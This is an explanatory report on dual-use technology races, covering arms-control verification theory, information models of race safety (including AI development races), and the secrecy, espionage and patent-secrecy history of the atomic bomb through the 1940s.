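# Managing secrecy, espionage and rivalry in dual-use technology races

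## What makes a dual-use technology race hard to manage

A dual-use technology race is a contest to be first to develop a capability with both military and civilian uses. States have run such races over nuclear energy, rockets, computing and biology. They have tried to manage them by keeping their own work secret, spying on the rival, denying it goods and know-how, and negotiating limits. The technology's civilian uses complicate all four approaches. A reactor that can supply a weapons program can also generate electricity for homes, so banning it would mean giving up that electricity, and a state that cheats can offer an innocent explanation.

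### Basic terms

According to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual use export controls*, European Union law defines a *dual-use* item as any item, including software and technology, that has both civil and military uses. *Definition of dual-use items*, a Luxembourg government guide on Guichet.lu, gives examples such as a computer of a certain capacity, which can be used to manufacture missiles, and a naturally occurring virus such as Ebola. Nearly every technology fits this definition to some degree, so the label alone is little help in judging how hard a given technology is to control.

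In a *technology race*, rivals compete to develop a new technology first, rather than to build more of an existing weapon. The Soviet Union and the United States were in a technology race to launch a satellite, which the Soviets did in October 1957 and the Americans about four months later. The American production of more than a thousand long-range missiles by 1965 was part of a more familiar kind of arms race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the difference matters because the winner of a technology race may gain a sudden jump in power, and because the development work can itself be dangerous, as when a pathogen escapes from a weapons laboratory.

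*Secrecy* means withholding information about a capability or a program. The Soviet Union ran its biological weapons program in "closed cities" that most maps omitted and ordinary citizens could not enter. *Espionage* is the covert collection of information that someone else withholds. According to *How Spies Operate*, a guide from Britain's security service, MI5, agents exploit trusted relationships and positions, while intelligence services increasingly collect over the internet, where theft is cheaper, easier to deny and can be immense in volume. Spying can also make a rivalry more stable. Between the world wars, the naval powers learned from spies and newspapers which battleships their rivals were building, and Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit this with making naval treaties possible.

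*Export controls* are legal limits on selling or transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. For example, the United States embargoed nuclear fuel exports to South Africa after the country's refusal to accept international inspection of its reactors aroused suspicion. South Africa still assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979.

### The transparency-security trade-off

Agreed limits look like the cheapest of these tools. The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016, and two rivals who both arm often spend the money only to end up roughly where they started. Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals seldom agree to stop because inspections can reveal more than whether a state is complying. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base. The usual explanation is that each side fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman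 find this incomplete, since a state that wants to prove its good faith can let inspectors in.

Their model has a state A, which monitors, and a state B, which might arm. Suppose B has promised not to arm but stays closed to inspectors. B can cheat in any period at a cost *k*, and with probability λ it gets the new weapon at once. If the attempt fails, A's own intelligence detects it with probability τ. B keeps the promise if

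δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value the deal creates by sparing both sides an arms race or a war. A can offer B at most S for complying, so S is also the most B can lose. G is B's gain from being newly armed, compared with its position once the deal has collapsed, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the expected punishment, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. When the gain from cheating is large, A needs a high τ, but dual use lowers τ because civilian activity gives cover.

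If A's spies and satellites cannot provide a high enough τ, B can open itself to inspection. This makes cheating easier to detect, but it also improves A's prospects in a war. B must therefore be open enough for A to trust it, but not so open that A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the bargain. Coe and Vaynman call these the transparency requirement and the security requirement. When no level of openness meets both, no deal is possible. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, a deal would always be available in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B could open up until cheating was no longer worthwhile. This result assumes that inspections cost nothing, which is roughly true compared with the cost of an arms race.

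The interwar negotiations fit the theory well. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited them without any inspections. But a factory making commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers, so limits on air forces needed inspectors, and Britain refused to accept them. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspections might reveal that stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". If France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany, had learned of the shortage, it might have concluded that the guarantee was worthless.

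Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is a harsher example. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs, though it meant to resume them once sanctions ended, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the obstruction to fear that inspections would endanger the regime. The organization that hid the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to inspectors would threaten the regime's internal security. Almost all the visits Iraq blocked involved his palaces and security services. Washington took the obstruction as proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament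 and protecting the regime. That claim is harder to accept because it assumes Washington wanted only disarmament.

How much an inspection exposes a state's secrets depends on what is banned and on the state. Inspectors need to visit only a few large plants to check a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs, but they would need to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning freely available material into bombs. Inspections put fewer secrets at risk in a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants than in one where the army owns the plants and the government hides the state of the economy. Negotiators can also design inspections to reveal less, or have a third party that both sides trust carry them out and report only whether a state is complying.

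### Distinguishability and integration

Coe and Vaynman leave open which technologies make the trade-off severe. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that this depends on two properties. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical form, whether its military and civilian versions are developed separately, how states deploy them, and how quickly one version can be converted into the other. A battleship is easy to tell from a freighter, but many military drones look just like commercial ones. *Integration* is how widely a technology is used across a country's forces and economy. Cheap technologies with many applications spread furthest. An inspector in a drone factory may learn about a whole family of military drones and about valuable commercial power systems, whereas an inspector in a nuclear plant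 learns little about tanks.

A treaty needs more monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, and that monitoring does more damage when the technology is highly integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. Vaynman and Volpe tested this idea on 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed character over time, so the test covered 29 episodes.

| Properties of the technology | Expected obstacle | Episodes | What the study found |
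|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable, little integrated | Minor | 2 | Agreements on long-range rockets after 1970 and on space technology before 1970 |
| Indistinguishable, little integrated | Detecting violations | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, with intrusive inspection or a narrow scope; none on early firearms, early rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Distinguishable, highly integrated | Exposing other secrets | 16 | Agreements in every episode, mostly relying on each state's own intelligence or on restricted inspection; victors imposed three of them on defeated powers |
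| Indistinguishable, highly integrated | Both at once | 5 | A ban on biological weapons without verification; no agreement on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or space technology after 1970 |

In the largest group, widely used technologies whose military and civilian versions are distinguishable, negotiators have found ways around the fear of exposure. Warships carried heavy guns and armor that merchant ships lacked, so the naval treaties did not need on-site inspections. When mobile or small weapons did require inspections, states limited inspectors' access. Under the Korean armistice, inspectors counted weapons only at designated ports of entry, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe restricted when and where inspections could take place.

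Nuclear technology is the main example of states overcoming the difficulty of telling civilian use from military use. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and the two uses look alike from outside. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a country's forces, so governments could admit inspectors without exposing much else.

*Dual Use Deception* calls the last row of the table the "dead zone", where a treaty needs intrusive inspection that the parties cannot accept. Technologies can move in and out of this zone. Long-range rockets became easier to control around 1970, when missiles went into silos while space launchers grew larger and stayed on visible pads. Satellites became harder to control, and repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. *The Manhattan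 Trap* (2025) agrees about AI in general, but not about controls on superintelligence.

By the study's own scoring, 23 of the 29 episodes strongly support the theory, one moderately supports it, five are neutral, and none contradicts it. This result warrants a little caution because the same researchers scored both the technologies and the outcomes, and some calls are debatable. Motor vehicles, for example, count as strong support although the study records only that no agreement exists. For drones and cyber weapons, it records that states considered an agreement and failed to reach one, but they may never have wanted one for motor vehicles. The dataset also leaves out components, support systems and means of production, which excludes semiconductors, high-performance computers and cryptography. Vaynman and Volpe explain that most of these would fall in the dead zone and make the theory look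 stronger than it is, since rivals had little reason to restrain them in the first place. The reasoning is sound, but it means that the framework applies to semiconductors and cryptography only by analogy.

### Knowing how far the rival has got

Information matters because it exposes cheating or weakness, and it also changes how a state behaves when there is no treaty. A government that believes its rival is close to success may cut corners, as the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb suggests, even if the rival is far from it.

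*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model of this problem that was designed for AI developers but applies to other races. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus *enmity*, which is how much a team minds losing, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as disaster.

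In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information made the race more dangerous, with some exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 1, and capabilities spread evenly from 0 to 2, the risk of disaster is zero when no team knows even its own capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when everybody knows everything. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak, so a reckless winner emerges only when all the teams are weak. When capabilities are public, a reckless winner can emerge whenever the top two teams are close. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge.

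In that model the higher score wins for certain. Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped this assumption, reasoning that research involves luck. In their version two states have capabilities *x*₁ and *x*₂ and choose safety levels *s*₁ and *s*₂, so that their performance is *k*₁ = *x*₁ − *s*₁ and *k*₂ = *x*₂ − *s*₂. State 1 wins with probability

P₁ = e^(mk₁) / (e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂))

and its expected payoff is

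u₁ = s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

The first term is the chance that state 1 wins and avoids disaster. The second is the chance that the rival does, reduced by enmity, η. The new parameter *m* is *decisiveness*. At *m* = 0, both sides are equally likely to win whatever they do. As *m* grows, small leads in performance settle the outcome, and in the limit the model reduces to Armstrong and colleagues' model.

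An example with public information shows how this works. Let *m* = 10 and η = 1, so that each state cares only about winning safely and its payoff is just *s*₁P₁. A little more safety makes a win more valuable but lowers the chance of winning, at a rate of *m*P₁(1 − P₁). The two effects balance when

s₁ = 1 / [m(1 − P₁)]

If the rivals are equally capable, each wins half the time and chooses a safety level of 0.2, so 80% of such races end in disaster, although neither side wants that or gains any advantage from its recklessness. For other values of enmity, equal rivals choose a safety level of 2/(*m*η), up to a maximum of 1.

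Suppose one state has a capability lead of 1, which is the most the other could make up by abandoning safety altogether. Solving the two conditions together gives a safety level of about 0.90 for the leader and 0.11 for the laggard. The leader wins about 89% of the time, and the risk of disaster falls to about 18%. More than half of that risk comes from the laggard, which seldom wins but is very likely to cause a disaster when it does.

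The risk depends on decisiveness (*m*), the degree to which small leads rather than luck decide the race. With *m* = 5, equal rivals choose a safety level of 0.4 and the risk is 60%. With *m* = 2, they take every precaution because cutting corners adds too little to their chance of winning. The finding of Armstrong and colleagues therefore holds only in part. Publicity makes rivals less cautious if it reveals that they are close, and more cautious if it reveals that they are far apart. When small leads decide the race, the first effect is stronger and publicity raises the risk. When luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge because it stops weak states from gambling that their rival is weak too. In the simulation that Emery-Xu and colleagues report, with η = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two above a decisiveness of about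 6.

However, Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that *m* is hard to quantify, which makes it hard for a government to use. They infer it from how confidently scientists of the time spoke about the remaining work. They suggest that *m* is low early in a race and rises as the path becomes clear, so the same disclosure might help in one year and do harm a few years later. Their historical examples illustrate this mechanism but don't really test it.

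The model also leaves out much of what governments do. States cannot change the capabilities they start with, leave the race, spy on each other or choose what to reveal. They play only one round and cannot make agreements. The only harm is an accident that hurts both sides equally, which fits an escaped pathogen better than a stolen chip design. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager caution against relying heavily on any one model, including their own.

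The lesson about openness can reverse when rivals can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low enough, firms that start level always race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader has reason to pause while safety research catches up. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that defects can build a bigger lead before the other reacts. Visibility, like monitoring in Coe and Vaynman's theory, exposes defection early enough for the rival to respond.

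Information can leak unintentionally. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that finds evidence that its system has a dangerous capability and must decide whether to warn others. A competitor that hears the warning learns about the hazard. It also raises its estimate of the laboratory's progress, because such findings are more common in advanced projects.

Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), paired volunteers chose in each round between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps. The unsafe move earned more immediately but added to the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The data supported neither of the study's preregistered predictions, that a higher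 maximum risk would make players more careful and that players' general taste for risk would predict their choices. Players did choose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so, with odds a little under twice as high in the fullest regressions. Players who were behind also tended to take more risk, but that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full regressions. These findings give some support to the idea that people in a race react more to their rival than to the danger, but they are exploratory and come from a game in which a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

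### Four questions for each case

The theories disagree about whether a rival should know more or less, and they treat secrecy, spying and inspection as things that either work or don't. The historical record is messier. Four questions make the cases comparable:

1. **Did the tool delay the rival, and by how long?** An embargo or a secret that holds for two years is worth something different from one that holds for twenty, and some rivals were not racing at all.
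2. **Did it reduce fear or risk-taking?** A tool may slow the rival and still leave both sides more frightened, since a state that cannot see its competitor has to guess.
3. **What did it cost civilian use?** Controls on a dual-use technology fall on power companies, manufacturers and researchers as well as on armies.
4. **How did it fail?** A spy, an independent discovery, a foreign supplier and a treaty without inspectors are different kinds of failure, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

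## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1949: secrecy, spies and a rival who was not racing

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered that neutrons can split the uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Physicists soon asked whether a splitting nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others in a chain reaction. If it did, uranium could fuel a power plant or an enormously powerful bomb. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Germany, the rival the Americans had feared, lost the war without building a working reactor.

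### Physicists censor themselves

Physicists began keeping nuclear secrets before any government did. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had fled to England from Nazi persecution, thought of a chain reaction in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew of fission. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent, and they disliked scientific secrecy on principle.

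When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard tried again to restrict publication. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!" Fermi thought it was cautious to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought caution meant assuming one would happen. In early February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris group was working on the same problem, that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on restrictions. No cable had come by March, when the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had found the same thing and had just asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, to hold its papers back.

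Nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction could sustain itself. Szilard and his friends therefore proposed a fuller scheme, in which authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts.

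Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and his group expected uranium to yield industrial power long before it yielded weapons. The French also doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group were promoting. If others published first, the French might lose the funding they needed for nuclear power research. An American news service had also wrongly reported that scientists in Washington had already announced the French discovery. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which started official research. The paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

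A pact would more likely have gained months than years. Bohr, Fermi and the French all pointed out that manuscripts passed around four countries would probably reach Germany, where fission had been discovered and scientists already understood its importance. Weart thinks the pact came very close to succeeding, which seems generous.

American physicists had more success with secrecy in 1940, with war under way in Europe. Szilard held back his own paper on how a reactor might work. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. But in June two Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection with fission published the first step of the same process, and British scientists protested. That month Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a committee of the National Research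 Council, began asking journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without government participation.

This secrecy also slowed the Americans. In *Security Classification of Information* (2002), a history of American classification, Quist judges that Breit and Lyman Briggs, chairman of the government's uranium committee, probably delayed work on a bomb significantly by being too secretive. Briggs failed to circulate an early draft of a British report that found a bomb feasible.

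### The withheld graphite result

The best-known argument for the physicists' censorship concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen and was very scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the result, but he kept it secret after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked.

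In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured neutron absorption in German graphite and concluded that it was unsuitable. The German program turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist also thinks it might have led the Germans to take a different approach.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) disputes this. Bothe put the absorption of pure carbon at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1, when a colleague had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8. (A millibarn is a unit for the probability of a nuclear reaction.) The modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2, so Bothe was wrong about that, but his figure was right for the graphite that Germany could make, which comes out at 7.7 millibarns when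 recalculated with modern data. That graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, a strong absorber of neutrons, and was less pure than any graphite Fermi considered.

The Americans solved the problem with hotter furnaces and an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, which physicists investigated in the winter of 1941–42. Germany's best manufacturer had relied on American petroleum coke until imports stopped in January 1940. It later used coke made from coal, which Germany lacked enough of even for its steelworks. Losing American coke may have harmed German work on graphite more than missing one paper did.

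In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen also discovered the boron independently and reported it within months of Bothe's experiment. The army circulated reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard of Hanle's result directly. By February 1942 the army knew that its sample had contained boron, but judged purer carbon practically impossible to produce.

The Germans would have learned sooner from Fermi's figure that purity was the problem, but it would not have given them the means to solve it. Park and colleagues conclude that a graphite reactor was infeasible for Germany in 1942, given its impure graphite, its shortage of coke and the demands of the war. American manufacturers had also insisted at first that removing boron was not worth the effort, but they had purer coke and, from 1942, the government's highest priority. Katja Grace's study of Szilard, summarized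 in MIRI's *New report* (2015), concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because Germany fell far behind for other reasons.

### How the silence gave the secret away

Censorship left a gap in the journals that an expert could notice. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. In 1942, while serving in the Red Army, he looked through recent foreign journals and found that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's short profile *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. He wrote to Stalin, urging him to resume Soviet research and start building one.

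Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* reports that Soviet intelligence learned of British and American work on a bomb shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports drew the Kremlin's interest. Flerov's letter is often credited instead with launching the Soviet program. On 28 September 1942 the State Defense Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research and report on a bomb by the following April. The army released Flerov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed his suspicion. His inference supported the spies' reports and would have been a valuable warning without them.

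Earlier open publication had also helped the Soviets. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (1941) cited recent papers, most of them published abroad, to argue for military work on uranium. By the time journals stopped publishing uranium research, Soviet physicists knew enough to understand why.

### Security inside the Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the bomb program in June 1942 and ran it as the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. Its central security rule was *compartmentalization*, which meant that workers received only the information they needed for their own tasks. Contractors received parts of blueprints, and the project split orders for raw materials among suppliers to hide what the materials were for. Quist traces the rule to civilian science administrators in 1940, who wanted to convince the armed forces that academics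 could keep secrets, although many scientists blamed Groves for it.

Compartmentalization slowed the work in at least one case. The Navy had been developing thermal diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, since before 1942. Groves knew of its pilot plant by December 1942, but the project did not adopt the method until 1944. By then, at least two scientists had broken the rules to tell Robert Oppenheimer, head of the Los Alamos laboratory, about it. An Army representative later told senators that the resulting plant had shortened the war by a week.

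Szilard made a much larger claim to the Senate in December 1945. He testified that compartmentalization had kept the Americans from realizing in autumn 1940 that they could produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb. In mid-1941 British scientists, who could talk to one another more freely, told Washington that it was possible. Without the delay, he said, the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. The dates don't support this, because the delay he described lasted ten months at most and the first test came thirteen months after the invasion.

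The historian Alex Wellerstein identifies three aims of the project's security. As *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on the atomic spies, summarizes his account, they had different results:

- **Keeping out the Axis powers.** This succeeded, though Germany had no large bomb project that could have made full use of stolen plans.
- **Keeping out wartime allies, above all the Soviet Union.** This failed.
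- **Keeping the project's scientists from seeing the whole, and keeping politicians and the public from learning that it existed.** This largely succeeded. Many American physicists guessed what was going on at Los Alamos, but they did not talk about it.

The third aim may have weakened the second. Groves worried that Congress would discover the project's enormous budget and cut it off, or investigate its leaders after the war. He later testified that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees. The FBI and Army intelligence, which were hostile to each other, split responsibility for catching spies. The project also needed the best scientists, and many of them sympathized with the Soviet Union.

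### Racing a Germany that had given up

Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort from the start. In 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. The fear was reasonable, since Germany had discovered fission and had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. But Germany was poorly placed to exploit the discovery. According to Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, it had no cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, while the United States had several.

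The German army stopped treating uranium research as a weapons project just as the American project was growing. After the defeat outside Moscow in December 1941, the army said it could support the research only if a use was certain in the foreseeable future. In February 1942 it concluded that the research would not decide the war and handed it to the civilian Ministry of Education. The US Army took over the American program about four months later. German secrecy hid the German program's weakness from the Allies, and the Americans hurried because they knew so little about it. This differs from the simplest race models, in which knowing more about a rival makes a race more dangerous.

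They learned in November 1944 that German research was still at an early stage, from papers that an American scientific intelligence mission called Alsos found in Strasbourg. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left Los Alamos a few weeks later because the reason for his work had gone. Almost nobody else left, partly because the war with Japan continued and the government had spent so much on the project that its leaders would have had to answer to Congress if it produced nothing. Habit also mattered. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that it had not occurred to him to reconsider his work when Germany was defeated. Scientists in Chicago had more time to think because they had largely solved their main technical problems. According to CERN Courier, Szilard, James Franck and others there tried to warn policymakers that the ideas behind the bomb could not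 stay secret.

### What the spies passed on, and why

The Soviet Union obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Its most important sources were two physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, came to the United States to work on the bomb. Hall, an American, was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* reports that the Soviets received the design of the plutonium bomb from both men and copied it for their first test. The second copy made it less likely that the design was American disinformation, which mattered because the heads of the Soviet program had reason to fear execution if the test failed. Fuchs and Hall also described methods of enriching uranium. Another spy, Russell McNutt, supplied plans of the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and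 Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, handed over a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

The stolen design was for a proven plutonium bomb, so it also helped the Soviet Union work around a shortage of high-grade uranium ore. The United States and Britain had tried to buy up the world's supply to keep it from the Soviets. The lower-grade ore that remained made a uranium bomb slow and expensive to build, but it was good enough for producing plutonium.

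Most of the spies acted out of conviction. Fuchs had joined the Communist Party because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. Hall told the Soviets that their country should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. Fuchs later took Soviet money, he said, to prove his loyalty. Payment made it harder for a spy to stop, because it removed any doubt about what the spy was doing and raised the likely penalty. Relatives helped several spies, including Fuchs. By the essay's count, Soviet spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's employees.

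American codebreakers exposed Fuchs and Hall after the war through Venona, a program that decrypted Soviet intelligence cables. The cables used cover names, and in 1949 investigators identified Fuchs as "Charles" and "Rest" by matching details in the cables to his background and movements. By then he worked at Harwell, the British atomic research center. An MI5 interrogator told Fuchs that the service was certain of his guilt, without saying how it knew, and let him believe that he might keep his job if he confessed. Fuchs confessed and went to prison. Hall did not confess, and the American government let him go because it could not use secret evidence in court and would not reveal that it could read Soviet cables. His role became public only in 1995, when the government declassified the decrypts.

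### How much time the spies saved

The Soviet Union tested its copy of the American bomb about four years after the original. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) cites estimates that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. On these estimates, espionage saved them two to three years, and perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly from four years to six or seven. Soviet physicists had made progress on chain reactions before the German invasion, and the country had strong schools of physics and chemistry and capable engineers. Holloway adds that the spies could have contributed more if Soviet leaders had paid more attention to their reports during the war.

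Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), doubts that the stolen data saved the Soviets any time. They did not trust it, and he thinks that checking, rechecking and adapting it may have used up whatever time it saved. But he concedes that they "surely saved much uncertainty".

*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* quotes both historians and sides mainly with Holloway, because checking a design should be easier than inventing one. That is plausible, particularly for a country short of high-grade uranium. But the estimate of two to three years is an untestable judgment about what Soviet scientists would have done without espionage. Both historians accept that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, and that stolen designs reduced the risk of a long delay from bad luck or mistakes.

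Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. The essay argues that he agreed partly because he expected Soviet nuclear weapons to deter the Americans, so even a small gain from espionage may have mattered. But there had been other changes too, including the communist victory in China in 1949, so espionage was at most one of several causes. The discovery of the spying also increased distrust while governments were discussing international control of atomic energy.

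### Publishing the Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after bombing Hiroshima, the US government released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The history described the science and the scale of the work but left out sensitive technical details.

Its supporters argued that citizens of a democracy ought to know about such a weapon, and that the Soviets could easily learn most of the contents anyway. Groves also had a security reason. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project, and journalists were looking for stories. A single authorized account would show former employees exactly what they could discuss, and would omit the sensitive parts that piecemeal leaks would include. He also feared that uncontrolled disclosures would start a public quarrel among scientists that would end up in Congress.

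Critics replied that an outline could save a rival a lot of time. Gordin thinks they were more right than wrong. The report showed how large an effort was needed and hinted at which methods worked. The Soviets used it as a checklist of problems in enriching uranium and as a textbook for thousands of engineers. Stolen papers would have made a worse textbook, because handing them out widely would have put the spies at risk. The spies instead filled in details that the report's outline left out.

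Some American physicists drew the opposite lesson from the report. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* recounts how a group at the University of Pennsylvania used it as a starting point for a textbook on fission. Their department chairman wrote in 1946 that any physicist in any country could have worked out the same material from the report and recent literature. If he was right, keeping the textbook from American students would have done little to slow the Soviets, but his argument also supports the critics' view that the report had given a lot away.

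### Information that is born secret

Congress chose stricter control. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 moved nuclear work from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called *Restricted Data*. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. Other American secrets become classified when an official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data is "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment someone creates it until officials release it. According to Quist, the rule applies even to ideas that private citizens develop without government money or information, so a person could in theory have no right to possess their own discovery.

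An early draft of the act would have left basic science free and restricted only technical know-how. Congress dropped the distinction because witnesses could not say where to draw it. News of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States broke in early 1946 and strengthened the case for tight control.

Much of the burden of secrecy fell on civilian industry. Companies that wanted to build power reactors had little access to the necessary data until 1951, when the commission let some of them join study groups. A new act in 1954 made more information available, and a permit program opened Restricted Data to business the following year. The government also used its powers against publishers. In 1950, at the commission's request, *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction against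 the magazine *The Progressive* over an article on the same subject, but dropped the case when essentially the same information appeared elsewhere.

The 1946 act also cut Britain off from American nuclear information, although British scientists had helped convince Washington that a bomb was feasible and had worked on it at Los Alamos. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to cooperate, but most members of Congress did not know this. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958. Denying information to an ally produced a third nuclear program that duplicated much American work, while the Soviets already had the information from Fuchs and Hall.

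### The cost of secret patents

Historians usually have to guess how much harm secrecy did, because nobody can see the inventions it prevented. In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) measured part of that harm for wartime technologies other than the bomb. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, with no right of appeal. A violator could lose the patent and, under a later amendment, go to prison. By June 1945 the office had issued 11,182 such orders, covering about one in 25 wartime applications, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. At the end of November 1945 it lifted nearly all of them at once. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, mostly on nuclear inventions. Gross leaves Manhattan Project patents out of his analysis.

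The mass release allowed Gross to compare long and short periods of secrecy. An order on an application from 1940 or 1941 delayed the patent by about two and a half years on average, while an order from 1945 hardly delayed it at all. Officials picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, which would bias a simple comparison of secret and ordinary patents. Gross therefore compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, then tested whether the gap differed between early and late applications. As a check, he did the same for patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret, and found no such difference.

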